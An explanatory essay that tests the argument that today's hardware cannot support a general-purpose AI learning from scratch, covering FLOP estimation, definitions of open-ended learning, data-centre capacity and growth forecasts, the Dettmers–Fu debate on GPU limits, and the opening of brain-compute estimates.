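# Can today's computers support a general-purpose AI that learns everything from scratch?

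## What exactly is the argument, and how is computation measured?

Most AI systems today are neural networks, which are programs that learn by gradually adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters, in response to examples or rewards. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so what AI can do has depended heavily on the computing power available. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) studied five prominent applications of deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, and found that progress in all five relied strongly on increases in computing power.

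Developers normally give a system a head start by training it on text, images and code that people have made. A more ambitious machine would do without. It would begin with no knowledge, work things out from its own experience, become competent across the board and keep learning for years, roughly as a child does. One sceptical argument holds that today's computers cannot support such a machine. In steps:

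1. An AI that starts with no prior knowledge needs at least X arithmetic operations to become general-purpose.
2. If it must go on learning over long periods, X rises.
3. Present hardware can supply only Y operations in any reasonable time, and Y is far below X.
4. So present hardware cannot support such an AI.

The numbered argument is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made for different purposes. Humphrys Computing's *"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI* lists related arguments that machines have too few neurons, too little data or too little time. The argument about time is closest to premise 2, since people take twenty years to grow up and a machine might need as long. A forum post, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, makes a claim similar to premise 1, that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is mathematically impossible. The post supports premise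 1 less than it seems to, because it argues against a mind that infers everything from almost no data, and a learner could start with no knowledge and then take in a great deal of data.

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the institute Ai2 who works on making neural networks run more efficiently, comes closest to advocating premise 3. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he asks readers to consider the physical reality of computation. His core claim in the FirstMark podcast *The End of GPU Scaling* is that graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) will not improve meaningfully. Dan Fu of Together AI replies in the same podcast that there is still room to make better use of existing chips. However, Dettmers argues against artificial general intelligence of any kind, whether or not it learns everything from scratch.

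If the premises hold, the conclusion follows. The argument depends mostly on the words "at least" in premise 1, which require showing that fewer operations would not be enough. This is much harder than showing that some number is enough, which someone can do for 10^24 operations by training a system with that many. Premise 2 is less important. If premise 1 already puts X above Y, the argument doesn't need premise 2, which matters only if the first stretch of learning would fit on present machines but the later years would not.

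### Amounts and speeds

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed, much as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. People use "compute" for both, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that they also use it for the hardware.

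Training compute is the total FLOP that go into producing a model. Running compute, which engineers call inference compute, is the FLOP/s that a finished model needs in use. X in the argument is an amount. Chip makers advertise speeds, so anyone who wants to compare the two has to bring in time:

Y = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual point of comparison, has a peak of 989.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 10^15, at 16-bit precision (each number is stored in sixteen binary digits), according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real run achieves, given that chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts utilisation at around 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs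 in *Estimation*, its counting rules. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the same relation to get training time from total FLOP, then multiplies by a further factor for restarts and debugging.

The formula also limits Fu's reply, because a run at 30 per cent utilisation could gain at most a factor of 3.3. That would be enough if Y fell just short of X, but would make no practical difference if Y were too small by a factor of a million.

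### Six operations to learn, two to run

Researchers estimate a language model's FLOP from its size and the amount of text it processes, rather than counting each operation. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Running the model takes about 2 × N operations per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived these estimates in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* for the transformer, the design behind most language models.

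The factor of 2 is there because the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. For example, a layer with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters, one on each connection. For each connection, the computer multiplies the input by the parameter and adds the product to a running total for the output, which makes six multiplications and six additions. A full network repeats this in every layer, and engineers call one run from input to output a forward pass.

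Training adds a backward pass, which takes another 4 operations per parameter. After the model makes a prediction, the computer measures the error and sends it back through the layers to find out how each parameter should change. This takes two matrix multiplications at every layer, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One combines the error with the layer's inputs to compute the change for each parameter. The other combines the error with the parameters to compute the error for the layer below. Each multiplication takes 2 operations per parameter, as the forward pass does, so training takes 6 in total.

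Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI checked the backward figure against operation counts from an Nvidia profiling tool. The backward pass took between one and three times as many operations as the forward pass, and close to twice as many in deep networks trained on large batches. The ratio can be lower because the first layer has no layer below it and so skips one of the two multiplications. It can be higher because updating the parameters also takes operations, 2 per parameter with the simplest method and about 18 with Adam, a popular one. The update happens only once per batch, and large batches contain a million tokens or more, so it adds very little computation per token. Hobbhahn and Sevilla warn that their profiler miscounted some operations, so the exact ratios are slightly uncertain.

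Training a model with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or between two and three weeks on 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. The largest runs are bigger: in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a few models had used more than 10^26 FLOP. Running the same 10^11-parameter model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a copy that produces ten tokens a second needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a five-hundredth of one H100's peak. That copy would take about 95,000 years to use as many operations as its training did. A computer that can easily run a mind may therefore be far too slow to produce one, so estimates of the computation needed to run a mind are little help in judging premise 1.

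The rule has known omissions. One is the work a transformer does to relate each token to the others in its context. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because their contexts were only 1,024 tokens long. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* adds a term for it, 12 × layers × width × context length for each training token. In a network of 80 layers and width 10,000, which has roughly 10^11 parameters, the term adds about 13 per cent at a context of 8,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it would be about seventeen times as large as everything else combined.

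The rule is also easy to misapply to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, so N has to mean the active parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and a first training stage, known as pretraining, of 23.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give 7 × 10^25, too high by a factor of 21. The lower estimate covers only pretraining and leaves out later training, which included four weeks of reinforcement learning (trial and error for a reward) on 10,500 GPUs.

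When developers do not publish a model's parameter and token counts, analysts estimate its training computation from the hardware used. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI multiplies this by the chip's peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, an assumed utilisation of 0.3 and the 86,400 seconds in a day to get 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. It considers its confident estimates accurate to within a factor of three and its speculative ones to within a factor of about thirty. That is crude by the standards of most engineering but precise enough here, because the argument claims only that one quantity is "far below" another.

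### Why TensorFlow has no training compute

These figures apply to models, not to the software used to build them. TensorFlow, for example, is a framework for writing machine learning calculations and running them on computers. Google released it in November 2015, and it has no training compute of its own.

With TensorFlow (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015), the programmer describes a calculation as a graph. The nodes are operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and the edges carry arrays of numbers from one operation to the next. TensorFlow automatically adds the nodes for the backward pass. It then assigns each node to a chip, inserts the steps that move data between chips, and starts each operation once its inputs are ready.

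Very little of this changes the number of multiplications. Multiplying two matrices of given sizes takes about the same number of operations in any framework, and many of TensorFlow's routines are thin wrappers around standard libraries for the chip in use. The framework can reduce the total by merging duplicate calculations, or increase it by discarding the results of the forward pass to save memory and computing them again later. A complete second forward pass would raise the 6 to an 8, but an increase of a third matters little when the quantities in dispute differ by powers of ten.

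A framework can greatly change how fast a model trains. When Abadi and colleagues moved Inception, an image-recognition network, from Google's earlier system to TensorFlow, training ran six times faster. The network was the same and the arithmetic for each image was nearly the same, but the machines wasted less time. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the infrastructure behind language models, also separates the amount of computation from its speed. For a run in PyTorch, another framework, it calculates the FLOP per token from the model's architecture and uses the record of the run to measure how fast the chips performed those operations.

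Inception also shows how the word "operation" can mislead. Its graph had 36,000 operations, in the sense of nodes, but recognising one picture took 2 billion multiply-and-add steps, or 4 × 10^9 FLOP. The 2N rule, a shortcut for language models, gives only about 27 million FLOP for the network's 13.6 million parameters. It underestimates Inception's computation by a factor of around 150 because image networks of this type apply the same parameters repeatedly across the picture.

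### General-purpose, from nothing, without end

X has no value until someone says what the machine must achieve, and the three phrases that describe it are all elastic.

Bengio and colleagues count an AI as general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks and is not specialised for one function or domain. By that standard, general-purpose AI has existed for years, and its makers built it from human data. Sceptics usually mean something more demanding. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) compare systems over a stated set of tasks instead of setting an absolute threshold. System A is more general than system B if it performs acceptably on more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on all the others that B can manage. This definition exposes a gap in premise 1, because X depends on which tasks are included and what level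 of performance counts as acceptable. Jiang and colleagues fall back on the tasks people do, would do or would benefit from, which is about as close as anyone gets to the set the argument needs.

There are degrees of "no prior knowledge." Human data, such as Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens, gives a learner the most. A learner without human data may still have rules. For example, a Go program that never sees a human game can start out knowing which moves are legal and what counts as a win, and can use that to look ahead. A learner that isn't given the rules may still have a simulator built by people, which enforces the rules and allows unlimited attempts. Even without a simulator, a learner has an architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers and the procedure for learning. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) treats such built-in structure, together with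 knowledge of the domain, as a large endowment that artificial agents have before learning starts.

Researchers have long disagreed about how much built-in knowledge a system can have and still count as starting from nothing. DeepMind's papers on its Go program, AlphaGo, and its successors described superhuman play from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) called those claims overstated and argued that AI needed to pay more attention to innate machinery. At the other extreme, *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes an "uninformed start" a condition of general intelligence. People plausibly meet that condition only when the cortex begins to develop, and even then the cortex has a structure that evolution gave it. Taken literally, then, "no prior knowledge" describes no known system,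 natural or artificial. A workable definition of learning from scratch is that the system uses no human data and starts with random parameters, provided that anything else it receives is stated plainly. Each further addition should lower X or, at worst, leave it unchanged.

Learning without end needs the most care. It differs from continual learning, which means updating a system in use without losing what it already knows. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system through an observer who watches what it produces, be that aircraft designs or ways of playing Go, and tries to predict what comes next. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system has to meet two conditions:

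- Novelty: whatever the observer has seen so far, some later item will be harder to predict. For every t and every T after it there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: seeing more always helps. For any t′ between t and T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television that shows random static fails the novelty test. The observer soon learns that it is static, and after that no frame is harder to predict than any other. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability test, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. AlphaGo passes both tests because its play kept surprising experts and they could still learn from it, but it passes only in Go.

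*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) calls a process open-ended if it keeps producing, from time to time and over an infinite horizon, things that an observer considers new. It does not require that the observer can learn from them. The infinite horizon is a problem for an argument about hardware, because no computer that runs for a finite time could be shown to meet it. A shortfall would therefore follow from the definition, whatever the chips could do. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended up to a stated time, so one could in principle put a number on X. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks were not rich enough and the network was not big enough.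 Better hardware would have helped only with the size of the network. A more recent proposal, *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), calls learning open-ended when ever more valuable performance requires new information at a rate that does not fade to zero. This fits premise 2 best because it describes a continuing requirement, though bits of information do not convert into FLOP at any fixed rate.

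### Testing the premises one at a time

The conclusion is about a machine with all three properties at once, so existing systems provide only partial evidence about it. A general-purpose model trained on human text shows that general-purpose AI is possible, but it doesn't affect premise 1. A program that masters Go without human games shows that learning from scratch can work, but only in one small domain with perfect rules. Similarly, hardware that cannot support all three properties together might still support any one or two of them.

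Each premise also requires a different kind of evidence. Premise 3 can be checked by counting chips and multiplying by how much each can compute. Premise 1 needs a lower bound on X, which could come from a mathematical proof or, less securely, from evolution, the one process known to have produced general intelligence without a teacher. The computation used by systems that have learned from scratch can only provide an upper bound, and only for the tasks those systems learned.

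Premise 2 depends on how much computation each second of learning takes, because twenty years of it adds up to a large amount only if each second requires a great many chips. Humphrys Computing describes a human childhood as fifteen hours a day of contact with the world, every day for twenty years. That is about 4 × 10^8 seconds. A single H100 running at full speed for that long would perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifteenth of the training run in the example above.

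## How much computing power is there, and can it keep growing?

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts its capacity in November at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips have the same combined peak speed as 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100s. If they work at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days, they perform

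1.5 × 10^6 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

In a full year, Colossus 2 could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations. This is a reasonable value for Y, the computation that present hardware can supply, if Y means what one project could get from one site. At that rate, Colossus 2 could train the 10^11-parameter model from the earlier example on 10^13 tokens in under three hours.

The sum overestimates the computing power available to one project, because no project has the whole site to itself. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to rent part of it. But a company can also use many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Adding Google DeepMind, Anthropic,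 Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI brings the total to about 6.1 million. By then, chip makers had sold about 20 million, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 5 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^28 |
| Meta's Hyperion site, due January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1.3 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^28 |
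| Five leading labs, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 2 × 10^28 | 8 × 10^28 |
| All AI chips sold by end of 2025 | 20 million | 7 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^29 |

The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected similar growth for the year. That would bring the total to about 60 million H100-equivalents. If all of them worked on a single problem for a year, they would perform a little under 10^30 FLOP, a rough upper limit on Y for any one-year effort. Most countries have far less computing power than this. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page cites a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia as a sign of China's shortage. The site has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

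A conclusion about today's computers depends only on today's figure, but growth determines how long that conclusion would stay true. If Y fell short of X by a factor of 100, hardware growing at 2.5 times a year would close the gap in five years. If the factor were 10^12, closing the gap would take thirty years of the same growth, and nobody can extrapolate the chip market that far.

### What developers have done with it

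The largest training run on public record used far less than this. According to Epoch AI, that run was for Grok 4, which Musk's company released in July 2025, and it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Colossus 2 could repeat it in ten days, and could repeat the training of GPT-4, which used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, in nine or ten hours.

The true record is probably higher, since the leading companies no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has had little data on closed models since early 2025. In its long-run trend, the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. If that held after Grok 4, the largest run by December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which Colossus 2 can do in 100 days. So the hardware for a run of that size exists, whether or not anyone has used it for one. Runs above 10^26 FLOP should no longer be rare. Grok 3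 was the first in Epoch AI's database, in February 2025, and an extrapolation from that database gives about thirty by the start of 2027.

Companies also have other uses for their chips. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving its around one billion users. Most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies across the industry test many training recipes at small scale before they commit to a long and expensive run. Grok 4 may show why, as assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The biggest known model is therefore a poor measure of what hardware can support. Using it to estimate Y would give a figure about 40 times too low, compared with a year on Colossus 2.

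Training runs this large are recent. The larger version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, had 340 million parameters, and by the 6 × N × D rule, training it took around 10^20 FLOP. Colossus 2 performs that many operations in less than a second, and training Grok 4 took a few million times as many.

Also in 2018, OpenAI's analysis *AI and Compute* reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Since 2020, growth has been fivefold a year. Over seven years, those two rates differ by a factor of more than 300, so extending OpenAI's trend to 2025 would have correctly predicted enormous growth but greatly overestimated the size of the models. Forecasts that extend the fivefold trend could be wrong in the same way.

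The fivefold yearly growth in training compute already looks hard to sustain, because the supply of chips is growing more slowly. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar rate for the leading machines, whose performance doubled every nine months. Each year they had 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Developers have also made their training runs about 1.4 times longer each year. Together, these three factors account for about 3.6-fold growth a year. The rest presumably comes from lower-precision arithmetic and from giving a larger share of the available chips to one run. Developers can't keep lengthening runs, lowering precision or increasing one run's share of the chips indefinitely.

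The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images and permits. At that pace, the largest site would have 6 million H100-equivalents around January 2028, but the largest that Epoch AI lists for that date is Hyperion, with 3.7 million. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a larger site would probably have to be under construction already. Based on known plans, growth in the record is about to slow to a doubling every ten or eleven months.

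### Four limits on growth to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training computation could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four possible constraints would allow, assuming that runs would last two to nine months.

| Limit | What developers could have by 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
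| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Training data | 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Communication delays | no fixed supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Its compute would exceed GPT-4's by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could produce only rudimentary text. Epoch AI found that electric power would probably limit training runs first, followed by chips.

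The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs 1,700 watts at peak, including cooling, networking and other overheads, so the run required 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needs by a factor of 24. Chips would do four times as much work per watt by 2030, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and the run would last three times as long. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

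Epoch AI estimated that one company could have 8 gigawatts for a single training run by 2030. Its estimate starts from US data centres, which had about 40 gigawatts of capacity and could have 90 by then. Ordinary internet services would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and devote 80 per cent of its share to one run. It would have to spread the run over several regions, because a single campus was unlikely to exceed 5 gigawatts. Each step is a guess about a share or a growth rate, so the final estimate ranges from 2 to 45 gigawatts.

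Chip production depends on two specialised steps, which are making high-bandwidth memory and packaging it together with the processor. The central estimate left 100 million H100-equivalents for the largest training run, after subtracting the chips that rival companies would use and those needed to serve existing models. Data looked less restrictive, because the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words, and images, audio and video might triple the usable total.

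A machine that learns from scratch has to generate its own experience, so it isn't limited by the supply of web pages. It needs computing power to produce its data rather than a way to collect it.

Communication delays set a limit that more chips cannot remove. The forward and backward passes have to go through the layers in order, and signals take time to travel between chips. Developers partly compensate by processing more tokens in each batch, but beyond a certain batch size, extra tokens improve the model little. Further training then requires processing more batches one after another, which takes time however many chips are available. Epoch AI estimated that this would limit training runs on current designs to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, well above the limits set by power and chip supply.

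### The forecast so far

If training compute grew at a steady rate from Llama 3.1 in mid-2024 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030, it would reach about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 and 10^27 at the end of 2026. Grok 4 used three times as much compute as this trend implied at its release. No published run has reached 10^27 FLOP yet, but Colossus 2 could complete a run of that size in about 19 days.

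Electrical power has also become available faster than Epoch AI expected. It thought data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030, and the Amazon site that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1.1 gigawatts. That site has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost around $35 billion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, forecast in October 2026 that the world's data centres would add 50 gigawatts in 2027 alone. Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 was that adding that much would take about six years, though that estimate covered only the United States. SemiAnalysis is less confident about 2028 and calls a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk to American construction.

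Chip output is also on course. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped enough Google processors, known as TPUs, to match the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings. If total sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, all the AI chips ever sold will pass 100 million H100-equivalents during 2027. By the scaling study's estimate, a single run in 2030 would need that many.

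Nine months on Colossus 2 would give about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, a fourteenth of the 2 × 10^29 forecast for 2030. To close that gap by the end of 2030, capacity for the largest run would have to grow by a factor of 1.9 each year. This is much slower than any recent trend, so the forecast looks cautious. However, the estimated limits from data and delays are untested, because no developer has reported a run large enough to reach either one.

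### Why runs don't last for years

The nine-month assumption matters because a developer could in principle get a larger Y from the same chips by running them longer. Companies have reason to avoid this, since a run that starts earlier uses older chips and methods, and a competitor who starts later can overtake it.

The best length for a run that must finish on a fixed date depends on how fast hardware and algorithms improve. Epoch AI assumes that each year hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth three times as much. A run that starts a year earlier therefore uses hardware and algorithms that are, combined, 1.35 × 3 = 4.05 times worse. If the run lasts d years, its useful result is proportional to d ÷ 4.05^d, which is largest when d = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.715 years (8.6 months). Given the uncertainty in both rates, the best length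 ranges from about six to fourteen months.

Leading training runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year and should reach this limit around May 2027, though it could happen anytime between August 2025 and September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need more chips to maintain the same growth in computation.

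This limit is the longest run worth doing, although physics allows much longer ones. If hardware stopped improving, the best length would rise to 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or almost eleven months. If methods stopped improving too, there would be no reason to end a run. Epoch AI also thinks that engineers can add new chips to a run already under way. A machine that learned for twenty years could therefore move to newer chips along the way, provided that its owners could transfer what it had learned.

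### Running out of other people's chips

The leading labs' computing power has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of the chip industry's output. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips, and the five largest developers had less than half. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total had tripled each year.

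Epoch AI calculates that if two companies start with a fifth of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Continued fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI data centres every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. It could keep doubling only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

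Money for more computing power is already getting tighter. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The companies can borrow, and a later analysis of Anthropic's expansion concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

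Y would keep growing even if spending slowed. If companies spent the same amount every year, they would still add chips to those they had, and each year's new chips would be better than the last year's. But growth would be much slower than fivefold.

### Dettmers's case that hardware is nearly exhausted

Tim Dettmers disputes the assumption that each year's chips will be better. His argument, published in December 2025, starts with the resources needed to move data. Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them from memory. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for multiplication, but they do much less to reduce those needed for moving data, which Dettmers argues rise with the square of the distance.

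He illustrates this with caches, the small memories inside a processor. A chip's several levels of cache all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their contents are farther from the arithmetic circuits. Memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Engineers could easily build a chip that performed 10^19 operations a second, as many as 10,000 H100s perform, but no memory could supply numbers fast enough to keep it busy. The FirstMark podcast discussion links this to the von Neumann bottleneck, the old problem that computers keep their processors and memory apart.

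Dettmers therefore claims that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once: 16-bit arithmetic, circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory beside the processor, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits lets a chip do roughly twice as many operations, but there are few bits left to remove. Dettmers has studied how few bits each number can have before a model's performance suffers, and thinks any further step would trade speed against memory. Better ways of connecting whole racks of chips could still help, until perhaps 2026 or 2027.

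Dettmers holds that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. While GPUs improved exponentially, they supplied most of that growth, so AI developers could get steady progress for roughly steady increases in cost. Without better GPUs, the cost has to grow exponentially. He accepted that larger models would be better, but he expected this kind of growth to become physically infeasible within one or two years.

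### Fu's reply

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises Dan Fu's argument that AI chips have unused capacity. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often achieved only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak speed, and models in use often achieved less than 10 per cent. Better software and 4-bit training could therefore yield another tenfold gain from existing chip designs.

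He also argues that a model reflects the chips its developer had when training began. The models on the market in December 2025 came from older hardware, and clusters of more than 100,000 new chips had barely begun to contribute. A plateau in those models, if there was one, would be weak evidence of what the new clusters would produce.

### A year later

Performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, after inflation, according to Epoch AI's figures for what companies spend on AI chips. But it hardly rose until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. This is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim that performance per dollar peaked in 2018. He could reply that Blackwell's support for 4-bit numbers is one of the improvements that can be made only once, and a single jump between generations isn't enough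 to rule that out.

Other figures support the same conclusion as the prices, though. The record for computing capacity at one site doubled every seven months, while the record for power doubled every ten. Together these imply that computation per watt grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, more than the 1.28 that Epoch AI's scaling study assumed. Broadcom shipped 65 per cent more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful.

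Dettmers's argument about data movement is better supported. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture capital firm Wing VC, compares Nvidia's A100, which came before the H100, with Rubin, which follows Blackwell. Between the two, low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times faster, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers, became only 11 times faster. So the imbalance he describes is real and getting worse. But memory bandwidth still grew by nearly 50 per cent a year over about six years, so the gains have not run out.

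How much the imbalance matters depends on the task. When a model writes one word at a time for one user, the chip has to fetch all the active parameters to do very little arithmetic. In training, the chip uses each parameter it fetches on a large batch of tokens, so it spends less time waiting. Newer hardware is also evidently better balanced for running AI agents. Epoch AI now measures how well AI hardware runs models in use, accounting for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while peak arithmetic grew 2.6 times. A machine that learns by trial and error should benefit, since it has to run its network to gain experience before it can train on the results.

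The first year of Dettmers's deadline of "one or two more years" has passed. The largest data centre had about 470,000 H100-equivalents in late December 2025 and has about 1.5 million today. Models have also kept improving. Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This fits Dettmers's prediction that exponential growth in computation produces a steady rise in points, although the points have no natural unit and a different scale could make the same progress look faster or slower.

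Dettmers's argument about cost has held up best. The cost of training a leading model has been growing 3.5-fold a year and the computation used fivefold, so each year developers get only about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar. Most of the growth in computation comes from higher spending. Epoch AI, which is far more optimistic about chips, also concludes that spending cannot keep rising at this rate for many years in an ordinary economy. Money is therefore the most likely limit on Y, and it will probably take effect later and more gradually than he expected.

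Fu's point about timing looks stronger than it did a year ago, because the largest data centre could now repeat the largest known training run in ten days. Part of this gap between capacity and known use may exist only because larger runs have been kept secret. His promise of a further factor of ten is harder to assess. Raising utilisation from 20 per cent to 40 per cent, which good runs already achieve, would give a factor of two, and even full utilisation would give only five. The rest would have to come mainly from 4-bit training.

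This dispute matters for premise 3 only if Y falls just short of X. If Dettmers is right and no chip ever improves again, Colossus 2 can still perform 2 × 10^28 operations a year, and companies can still buy more of the same chips. If Fu is right, the same site might perform 10^29 or a little more.

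## How much computing power does it take to run a general-purpose AI?

A finished AI has to run at a reasonable speed, since one that thought thousands of times more slowly than a person would have little use. Today's computers already run language models fast enough, but these models can't yet do everything people can. The human brain is the only known system that can, so most estimates of the computing power needed start with it.

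Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, produced the best-known estimate in 2020 after consulting more than 30 experts. He explains in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* that he was looking for a speed that would be enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. A lower speed might also be enough, just as a bridge made of 100,000 bricks might have stood with fewer. The sceptical argument depends on the minimum speed, which Carlsmith's numbers don't establish.

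### Counting spikes

Brain cells called neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. A spike travels to many junctions, called synapses, and at each one it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's main method multiplies three quantities:

speed = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, much less often than the 10 to 200 times a second in many older estimates. That gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second. A simple model of what a spike does at one synapse takes about one operation, and he allows up to 100 in case real synapses are more complicated. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

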